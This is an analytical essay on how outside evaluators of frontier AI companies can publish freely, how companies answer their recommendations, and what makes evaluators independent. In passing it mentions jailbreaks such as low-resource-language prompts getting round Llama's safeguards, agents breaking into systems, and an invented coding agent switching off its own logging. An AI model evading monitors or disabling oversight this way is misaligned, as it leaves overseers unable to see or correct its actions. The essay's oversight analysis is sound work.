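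In September, evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. On October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, as Reuters reported.

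The companies had more control over what was published, because they chose their evaluators and no law or agreed standard set the terms. The White House accord did not specify how independent reviews should work. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even if nobody says so.

### The cost of an unused veto

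In October 2024, Chowdhury's firm worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a study that was never published. Over two days, about 40 researchers looked for ways around the safeguards of several AI systems and found 139 new ones. Meta's Llama model, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Telugu or Marathi. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The effect on the public was the same as if a company had blocked the report. Outsiders found out the following summer because insiders talked to a journalist.

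A company's veto over publication does damage even if the company never uses it, because when no adverse report appears, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the company suppressed the findings.

Let *p* be the chance that the company has a serious problem, *d* the chance that the evaluator finds an existing problem, and *q* the chance that an adverse finding gets published. If there is a problem, an adverse report appears with probability *dq*, so the chance of a problem and no adverse report is *p*(1 − *dq*). Assume that the evaluator raises no false alarms. Then a company without a problem, which has probability 1 − *p*, never gets an adverse report. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a serious problem when no adverse report has appeared is

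*p*(1 − *dq*) / [*p*(1 − *dq*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious problem, and an 80% chance that the evaluator would find it if it existed.

| Chance that an adverse finding comes out (*q*) | Chance of a serious problem if no adverse report appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0 | 30% |

If every adverse finding is published, a reader who sees none lowers their estimate of the chance of a problem from 30% to 8%. If only one in ten is published, the estimate barely changes.

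Readers have to guess *q*. A company might have a veto that it would never use, which its managers know but the public does not. If readers think the company is as likely to suppress every adverse finding as to publish everything, they will set *q* at 0.5 and put the chance of a problem at 20%. Although the company has suppressed nothing, the evaluator's work reassures readers less than half as much as it could have.

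Since *d* and *q* appear only as a product, good access can't make up for a veto. An evaluator who finds every problem but gets only half of them published gives readers no more information than one who finds half the problems and publishes them all. A company's veto therefore removes much of the public benefit of letting outsiders examine its systems, even if the company spends millions on it.

In this model, an adverse report proves there is a problem, whatever the value of *q*. The veto therefore makes only good news less credible, so a company with nothing to hide has the most to gain from giving up the veto.

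If a company vetoes a report, readers might still infer that the findings were bad, provided they know that an assessment is under way and that the company would gladly publish a good result. This is a reason to name evaluators in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the autumn. But a company with approval rights rarely needs to block a whole report. It can ask the evaluator to remove the worst finding, and what remains looks like a favourable report. A late report may also have an innocent explanation, such as slow legal review. And where the contract is confidential, the public may never learn that an assessment took place.

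The formula simplifies the real situation. Findings come in degrees, evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, and a company would probably resist the most serious findings hardest, so *q* may be lowest for those. Abolishing the veto would not raise *q* to 1, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may withhold something. METR has admitted that such worries affected its Hugging Face report. If evaluators withheld one adverse finding in ten, the reader's estimate would be 11% instead of 8%.

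### Do companies need a veto?

Companies have good reasons to see a report before the public does. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and both companies have trade secrets and security details to protect. It is unclear whether weaker powers over publication would be enough to address these concerns.

To protect a trade secret, a company needs to remove particular facts. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed part of one agent's name and some quantities to protect intellectual property. It also limited quotations of raw reasoning. The investigators could still explain what the agents did and why.

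Deciding what to publish is harder when a company's secret is also the main evidence for a conclusion about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions, and this happened in METR's study of research acceleration. No publication rule solves the problem completely, but the evaluator can publish its conclusion and state that the company has withheld the evidence. A second evaluator with access could then read that evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion. Letting the company veto publication would protect the secret no better than redaction does, and might also keep readers from seeing the conclusion. Redactions could also expire, since an AI company's secrets become outdated quickly. OpenAI already accepts a two-year limit for some confidential information, though not for trade secrets.

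Security is a stronger reason to delay publishing a finding than to delete it. If an evaluator finds a way to hide an agent's actions from the monitors, publishing the method before the company has fixed the flaw would be reckless. The delay needs a fixed limit, because otherwise the company could postpone publication indefinitely by never fixing the flaw. A few details, such as how to get a model's help with a biological weapon, will stay dangerous. It is enough to redact those details and label the redaction honestly.

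Outsiders often make mistakes when they describe an unfamiliar system, and often only the company can spot them. If the company has a right to comment on a draft, the evaluator can correct what it agrees is wrong, and the company can publish its objections to the rest. OpenAI already lets evaluators check the facts in its summary of their findings before it decides what to print in the system card. Evaluators could likewise make the final decision about what their own reports say.

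Anthropic argues that it should approve new evaluators' reports because the two sides are still learning to work together. A new evaluator may well fail to recognise a trade secret, but Anthropic could mark the secret passages itself. Requiring approval also lets it block findings that contain no secrets. This is tolerable for a short trial, such as SecureBio's current review, but it makes a clean report by SecureBio less reassuring than one by METR.

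Companies could therefore protect nearly everything they say they need to protect through narrow redactions that the evaluator can describe, a short comment period, and a limited delay in publishing unrepaired flaws. A veto adds protection against embarrassment, which an outside evaluation should not give them.

### How to read an evaluation report

The terms of an evaluation, starting with its scope, are worth reading before its findings. OpenAI recommended in May 2026 that reports specify which claim the test set-up was meant to examine. Readers can easily misjudge the scope, as the Hugging Face report shows. METR's account is 91 pages long but deals mainly with a single week, whereas the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole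 period in less depth.

A good report also lists what the evaluator asked for and did not get, as Transluce has promised to do. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether "we found no evidence" means that the evaluator searched everywhere or that the company withheld the relevant records. METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

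The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's evidence and had no redactions to comment on, but much of that evidence was never public, and METR did not review the decision to leave it out. Readers learn more from a plain statement of whether the missing material matters to the conclusions, and from the terms the evaluator worked under, which show whether the evaluator was free to say that it does.

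It also helps readers to know who paid for an assessment. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free credits, and its Hugging Face report discloses both.

Finally, an honest report includes the questions that the evaluator could not answer. Apollo plans to include these in both of its reports on OpenAI. It has also disclosed a refusal before, in *Scheming research*, its public list of the models it has assessed. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 states that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. If Apollo had left the model off the list, few people would have noticed. METR also keeps a dated list, which includes reviews of several successive Anthropic risk reports, so readers can check whether the next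 report gets a review and ask why if it doesn't.

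## How can a company commit to answering in public, and does that work?

A company can ignore a published report even if it could not censor it. A response commitment is a company's promise to answer each published recommendation in public, by a deadline and with reasons. The company can still refuse a recommendation.

### The parts of the promise

A full commitment has seven parts:

- The evaluator numbers its recommendations, so that the company can't answer the report as a whole and skip the awkward item.
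- The company answers by a fixed deadline.
- It accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation. If it partly accepts one, it specifies which part.
- It gives its reasons.
- It names a person who is responsible for the work.
- It sets a date for finishing the work.
- The evaluator later publishes a verdict on whether the company's action closed the matter.

A company may accept a recommendation sincerely and then neglect it as the next launch approaches. Naming a responsible person and a finishing date makes this easier to notice. A verdict on whether the work is finished also matters, because the company and the evaluator may disagree about what counts as done, as OpenAI and METR did in 2025.

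### OpenAI's answers on gpt-oss

METR made 17 recommendations in its review of OpenAI's attempt to retrain gpt-oss into a dangerous tool, and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the others, and said in the model's public documentation that it had adopted nine.

One of the adopted recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test of whether a model can detect errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model that passed it too might count as dangerous. METR asked OpenAI to train gpt-oss on data more like this test, and OpenAI added a set of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

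OpenAI did not adopt METR's only suggestion for a safeguard, which METR had given low priority. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for the review had covered safeguards, but the final version did not.

The most revealing exchange was about an urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly followed. METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, one of the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, after OpenAI had published its paper on the experiments, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical capability in advance. It did not share those thresholds or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders still could not check whether gpt-oss was below them.

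METR found that OpenAI had implemented eight recommendations, one fewer than OpenAI claimed. The difference may be the recommendation about criteria, which METR counted as only partly addressed. OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven, so it seems to have taken METR's priorities seriously.

But OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the most important decision, which was whether OpenAI should release the model's weights. A company can easily accept many recommendations if it invites only quick and convenient ones.

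### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic has answered METR mainly by revising its own reports. METR repeated one criticism, about a staff survey, across its reviews from the spring of 2026, and the underlying question came up again in November.

In February, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The argument rested mainly on a survey in which, according to Anthropic, none of 16 employees thought the model could do so within three months, even with better supporting software. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions, one for Anthropic's text of February 11 and one for its revision of March 3. In both, METR objected that such a small survey would not reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR also thought "0 of 16" overstated the result. Three employees had first answered that replacement was likely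 and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25, and Anthropic revised its report six days later. METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical one would make it disagree with the report's main conclusion. It had no critical objections to the first version, and the revision led it to withdraw two significant and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR objected that they could also arise in other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce such goals.

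The objection to the survey remained, and METR advised Anthropic to develop a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous abilities. A company can repair an argument in six days but can rarely collect new evidence that quickly, so a commitment to respond needs a separate date for finishing the work.

Anthropic's February report on automated research relied on the same survey, and this time METR saw the questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would therefore have given the same answer. Staff also read in the survey's opening line that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. One of the five employees Anthropic had contacted did not answer,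 and Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

METR again wrote two versions of its review. In the second, it removed its objection to the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also removed a complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements that the survey asked about. It kept its criticisms of the sample size, the answer options and the framing. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", surveying more people in neutral language, and tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

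METR was giving Anthropic credit for corrections that the public could not yet see. In March, it had also expected the public report to eventually resemble the revised text in content, though perhaps not in wording. Both times it told readers to rely on its review of the original, and it promised another review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. These precautions were sensible, but an evaluator cannot verify a correction before the company makes it.

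METR had objected in May that AI could dramatically speed up AI research without fully automating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond changes in wording and includes an updated threshold for automated AI research, which is two years of progress in one year. This threshold fits METR's objection because it measures a speed-up, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change. The report also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which had been one of METR's two main concerns in March.

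METR's October review covered misalignment, so automated research came up again only in November, when METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Those models were newer, so the survey's answer about Opus 4.6 may still have been right. But the November finding depended on the kind of evidence METR had asked for in May, and a survey whose lowest option was "less than 50%" could hardly have produced that finding.

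Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied publicly on the day METR published. ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks". The analysis would cover where the company stood against its safety policy and what new security measures it was taking. McCandlish is the officer responsible for that policy, so Anthropic already has an obvious person to handle such replies. The reply did not give a date for the analysis or respond to METR's points one by one.

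Anthropic's revisions show that it listened, but readers have to compare two versions of each review to find out which criticisms it accepted, and they still can't tell why it left the other points alone. METR also withdrew some objections after Anthropic explained itself privately. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic told METR the cause but did not make it public. A duty to answer in public would have required Anthropic to publish the explanation or say that it was secret.

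### Three bodies that cannot give orders

AI companies have not been answering evaluators long enough to show whether the practice lasts. Two American government bodies and one private board have longer records of making recommendations they cannot enforce.

| Body | Who has to answer | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The US energy secretary | 45 days to accept or reject, then normally 90 days to produce a plan | Secretaries have accepted nearly all of about 60 formal recommendations, at least in part |
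| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The US transportation secretary | 90 days | By the NTSB's count, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of over 15,000 recommendations |
| Oversight Board | Meta | 60 days | By the Board's count, Meta has implemented or made progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations |

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. If the energy secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board can reaffirm it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress. If the secretary accepts it, the department normally has a year to carry out its plan and must tell Congress if it needs longer.

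The procedure makes refusing a recommendation awkward but has not always got the work done on time. In 1994 the Board asked the department to stabilise plutonium and other hazardous material left over from weapons production, the most urgent of it within two to three years. The secretary accepted, but the department fell far behind, so the Board issued a new recommendation on the same subject in January 2000.

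The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and issues safety recommendations. By law, the transportation secretary must say whether the department will carry out a recommendation fully, partly or not at all, with a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. Railways, manufacturers and state governments also receive recommendations, but this law does not require them to reply. The NTSB then judges the response and publishes the recommendation's status. It can close the recommendation as "acceptable action" or "unacceptable action", or keep it open while work continues. The exchanges between METR and the AI companies mostly lack a published judgment of the company's response.

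The NTSB's best-known failure concerned positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train before certain collisions and derailments. The NTSB called for such a system in 1970, after a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969. Railways considered it too expensive. Congress made it compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. In those five decades the NTSB investigated more than 150 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed more than 300 people.

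Meta's Oversight Board is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator because Meta set it up voluntarily and pays for it through a trust. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In 2023 the Board called on Meta to suspend the accounts of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, for at least six months over a video that threatened political opponents with violence. Meta refused and gave its reasons. Many people disagreed, but Meta's commitment to answer in public worked as intended because everyone could see the decision and dispute the reasons.

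The commitment did less to constrain Meta in January 2025, when the company announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. A company that has promised to answer recommendations can still make its biggest decisions before anyone can make recommendations about them.

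The three success rates are not comparable. The nuclear board's figure counts promises, the NTSB's counts action that the NTSB found satisfactory, and the Oversight Board's includes unfinished work. All three also weight trivial and vital recommendations equally. A company that carries out nine of ten recommendations has a 90% success rate, even if the tenth would have removed half of the danger.

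The figures also don't show how much would have happened anyway, since a body can raise its acceptance rate by recommending what the recipient already planned to do. Still, the figures suggest that organisations obliged to answer in public usually accept most of an adviser's recommendations. Expensive changes are harder to secure and may need pressure from someone with more power than the adviser, as was the case with the railways.

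### Complying on paper

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitors cover too few of its internal agents, and the company replies, "We agree that monitoring is essential and will continue to strengthen it." This sounds like acceptance but doesn't say what the company will do. The company's commitment to answer in public can rule out such replies by requiring it to state what it will do and what evidence will prove that it has done it. The evaluator can then treat any acceptance without these details as a rejection.

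Evaluators can also make evasion harder by writing recommendations that are easy to check. In March, METR advised Anthropic to extend monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Anyone with access to the records could confirm whether Anthropic had done so. METR also recommended "broadly investigating" whether Anthropic's alignment measurements were improving because of narrow fixes or better training overall. That investigation may be just as important, but a company could claim to have done it after only a few hours of work.

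A company can also respond to a recommendation by saying that it already does the work described, which is one of Meta's standard answers to the Oversight Board. This may be true, and a company shouldn't have to start a new project when an existing one is adequate. The Oversight Board separately counts the recommendations that Meta says it has implemented or already follows, but for which it has published no evidence. An AI company could support such an answer by stating when the work began and showing the evaluator the results. If the problem arose while that work was already under way, the evaluator has good grounds to reject the answer.

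A company can also easily accept a recommendation and never mention it again. A public list of recommendations, with a status and next due date for each, would help. If the company provides no evidence by that date, the item becomes overdue, and the evaluator's staff don't have to decide whether to embarrass the company by saying so. The item stays on the list until the evaluator closes it, even if the responsible employee leaves or the company withdraws the model.

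One of Anthropic's revisions, adding the word "modest", would make its description of the survey more accurate but would not make the survey better at detecting dangerous abilities. Evaluators should keep corrections to a report separate from changes in what the company does, because a long list of accepted edits can make a company look more responsive than it is.

A commitment to answer every recommendation in public could also give a company more reason to persuade the evaluator to soften or drop the awkward ones before publication. METR's habit of publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised text is a good defence, since readers can see which objections disappeared.

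Companies need to be able to reject an evaluator's recommendations without disgrace. An evaluator with a few months' experience of a company's systems will sometimes recommend something useless or harmful. For example, a monitor that blocks too much legitimate work may lead staff to find ways around it. If readers treat every rejection as a scandal, companies will accept every recommendation in vague terms. When the reason for a rejection is a trade secret, the company can give it to the evaluator, who can tell the public whether it justifies the decision.

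### No standing promise yet

No frontier developer is known to have made a standing commitment to answer every recommendation by a deadline. OpenAI's response on gpt-oss covered a single project, and the company said afterwards that it hoped, but did not promise, to use the same kind of review in other cases where outsiders cannot easily run the tests themselves. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's safety policy commits it to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic could keep that commitment by having its reports reviewed, without answering the reviewers.

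Anthropic's terms for METR, Dario Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators and METR's October proposal, all from autumn 2026, would help outsiders find and publish problems. As announced, none of them obliges the company to reply. A promise to respond would be a much smaller concession than the access Anthropic has already granted, since the company would not have to share any new confidential information.

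### A model commitment

A company could adopt the following text:

> We will publish an answer to every numbered recommendation within 30 days of an evaluator's report. We will accept, partly accept or reject each one and give our reasons. When we accept one, we will name the person responsible, the completion date and the evidence we will provide. We will publish our progress every 60 days until the evaluator closes the item. If our reasons would reveal a secret or an unfixed security flaw, we will give them to the evaluator instead, who may say publicly whether they justify our decision.

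Take the invented coding agent from the start, which switched off its own logging three times. Suppose that an evaluator publishes its report on March 1, 2027, and that the fourth recommendation deals with the agent. The public record might then look like this by the end of June:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 4 | Prevent internal coding agents from changing their own logging, and alert a member of staff within 10 minutes whenever logging stops |
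| Answer (March 31) | Partly accept |
| Reasons | The company will block the changes. It rejects the 10-minute limit at night, when too few security staff are on duty, and will pause the affected agents until morning instead |
| Responsible person | Head of internal security |
| Finishing date | May 31 |
| Evidence | The evaluator may make 200 attempts to switch off an agent's logging |
| Evaluator's verdict (June 30) | Still open. All 200 attempts failed, and pausing the agents is an acceptable alternative to the night-time alert. But the block does not cover agents on an older research cluster |

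The partial rejection improved the result, since a paused agent can do no harm while everyone is asleep. The 200 failed attempts are decent evidence that the block works on the agents it covers, although by the earlier calculation they are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. The evaluator found the gap on the older cluster only because it checked the work itself. If the company had been allowed to close the item, it would probably have done so on May 31, and agents on that cluster would still have been able to switch off their logs.

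## What makes an evaluator credible?

Most readers of an evaluation can't repeat the tests, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who ran them. They can ask whether the evaluators are competent, are independent of the company, explain their methods, and have ever published findings that powerful people disliked.

A developer's own safety team usually knows its models better than any outsider, but the developer pays the team's salaries and can overrule it. A retired judge with no ties to the industry would be far more independent, but in 2025 would probably have accepted Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic revised that answer only after METR asked for details.

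Competent and independent evaluators can still choose a bad test, and outsiders will notice only if the evaluators explain what they did. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state what they measured, how, and why those choices suit the purpose. For example, if a test of "deception" counts every wrong answer as a lie, a reader who has the scoring rules can spot the mistake. But the reader can't tell from the scoring rules which results the evaluator left out.

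An evaluator's promise to publish bad news means little until it has bad news to publish. METR has kept that promise more than once, most recently when it criticised Anthropic's public risk report in November. But if an evaluator later takes a large contract from the company it examines, its past candour becomes weaker evidence that its next report will be candid.

### Where dependence comes from

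Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters is a concern. The choice matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five evaluators working independently has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that commits to one of them in advance gets a clean report 20% of the time. A company that could try all five in private and publish only the most favourable report would get a clean one about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Naming the evaluators in advance prevents this, but the company can still pick one whose methods it expects to be lenient.

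Payment creates another problem. A fee that depends on the result is plainly corrupting, but even a fixed fee gives the evaluator a reason to want the next contract. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry as "Is my business going to dry up?" Other business with the company can matter more than the fee, because a firm may earn much more from selling a developer's products than from evaluating that developer.

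People also move between evaluators and companies. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that METR helped to launch, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and the standard's checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question misses people who have just left a company or are about to join one. In METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in the report. But a person who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and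 that report's checklist does not mention the move.

Other fields have stricter rules. The journal PNAS treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The main American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a researcher who is negotiating for a job explain the data but not write the conclusions.

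The company can also withdraw access. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. This is probably the hardest pressure on METR to remove, because even a well-funded evaluator can't study a company that shuts it out. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 offers no remedy for it. A contract could help by setting a minimum term, requiring several months' notice and making the company publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early.

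### Four evaluators and their money

| Evaluator | Who pays | Other ties to developers | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Free use of models, shared workspace, friendships | No money from AI companies; a conflict-of-interest policy |
| Apollo Research | Generally the client, at market rates | Hopes of repeat work | No fees that depend on the result; staff with a financial interest stand aside |
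| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic; payment terms with OpenAI not announced | Anthropic's investment, made while Goodfire was not yet assessing OpenAI | AEF-1, if Goodfire follows it, requires disclosure of a competitor's stake |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic | None announced for this conflict |

METR lists among its donors the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), METR records the conflicts of interest of the staff involved in each risk assessment and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially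 less trust in the assessment". This is a good question, but METR itself judges how an outsider would answer it.

The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of METR's free credits. That is about 0.6% of the $71 million in donation commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026, so METR could afford to buy the credits for a project of that size and remove one of its ties. It is unclear whether it could afford to do so for all its work.

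Apollo Research asks clients to pay "fair market value", arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should grow into an established industry. It refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Fees let an evaluator grow without depending on a few rich donors, but they also make the companies it evaluates its customers. Apollo publicly refused to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that it is willing to disappoint a developer.

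Goodfire's conflict is unusual because the money came from a rival of the company it is assessing. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, 19 months before OpenAI announced its assessors. If Anthropic still owns the shares, it could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, and OpenAI might fear that its secrets will reach Anthropic. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from having such control. The danger to readers is limited for now because Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

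Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude and help companies adopt it. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. If Faculty concluded that Claude was unsafe for some purpose, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps to sell. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this conflict.

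Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but conceded that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights this concession. Accenture can supply staff far faster than a nonprofit can hire them, and it is large enough to survive the loss of one client. Those are good reasons to use Faculty for routine testing, but poor reasons to rely on its verdict about whether Anthropic should delay a launch.

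### The evaluators' letter and Anthropic's conditions

The evaluators' September letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum and appeared on the day Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture. The signatories want embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reports three minimum requirements for this:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
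- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

On an ordinary reading, Accenture fails the second requirement, and Tom's Guide also pointed out this conflict. METR meets all three requirements. Apollo's published rules are also compatible with them, because the letter does not rule out fixed fees. Goodfire is harder to judge, because a minority investment may give Anthropic no say in how Goodfire is run.

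In October Anthropic set out four conditions, which Clubic summarises. An evaluator needs specialised expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It needs independence, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. It also needs access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish. Whether Faculty meets the second condition depends on how much of its income comes from Anthropic, which the companies have not announced. None of the four conditions covers who chooses the evaluator, so a company could satisfy them all and still pick the least critical qualified candidate.

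### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

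1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers to measure the pollution again at randomly chosen plants and compared the results with the auditors' figures.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

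Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed group and kept misreporting at the others. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters, so an evaluator's reputation for integrity is a weak substitute for a sound contract.

The experiment applies only partly to AI. The changes were introduced together, so the researchers could not determine how much each one contributed. The engineers could also re-measure a chimney's emissions and compare the numbers, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will escape control. And the plants probably cut their emissions because the regulator could punish them once it had honest figures, so honest reports about an AI company may have less effect if nobody can act on them.

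Credit ratings show how badly evaluation can fail when the seller of a product chooses the evaluator. Bond issuers have mostly paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a bundle of mortgages to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some of these deals, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never created the board. This suggests that assigning evaluators is hard to put into practice when the industry benefits from choosing them.

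### Assigning evaluators and pooling the money

Anthropic has suggested a remedy similar to the Gujarat reform. Evaluators would be rated on the quality of their work and assigned to developers, so that a company could not choose a lenient one.

The field may be too small to assign evaluators at random. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Their skills also differ, so choosing at random between SecureBio and Goodfire, for example, would make no sense. A developer would want to check an evaluator's security before giving it access, too. A realistic version might have each developer approve a panel of qualified evaluators for each subject in advance, and an outside body pick one from the panel.

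Rating the evaluators is harder still. Developers would rate the most agreeable evaluator highest, and evaluators would learn to report more alarming findings if the rating body counted them. The re-checks in Gujarat are a better model. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the first one's tests, or read the same 200 transcripts without seeing the first one's notes, and the rating body could publish how often they disagreed. The disagreement rate would measure how careful and honest evaluators were on work that can be checked, but not whose overall judgement of risk was right. Re-checking is also the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to start with, since it needs only two evaluators with access to the same evidence.

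Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one company. If each of the six companies whose executives signed the White House accord paid $20 million a year, the pool would have $120 million a year, somewhat less than METR would raise in a year at its recent rate. But if the companies also controlled the board that spent the money, they could still favour gentle evaluators as a group. The pool would need an independent board, and companies would need to commit money several years ahead so that none could stop paying after a bad report.

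Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that AI should have trusted inspectors before its first disaster. Its model is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began in the 19th century when steam boiler owners jointly paid for inspectors after a series of explosions. The German precedent is encouraging about joint funding, but boiler inspectors could learn what a sound boiler looked like from thousands of others. Boiler owners also had a strong interest in safety because an explosion could harm them, whereas an AI company's risks fall mostly on other people.

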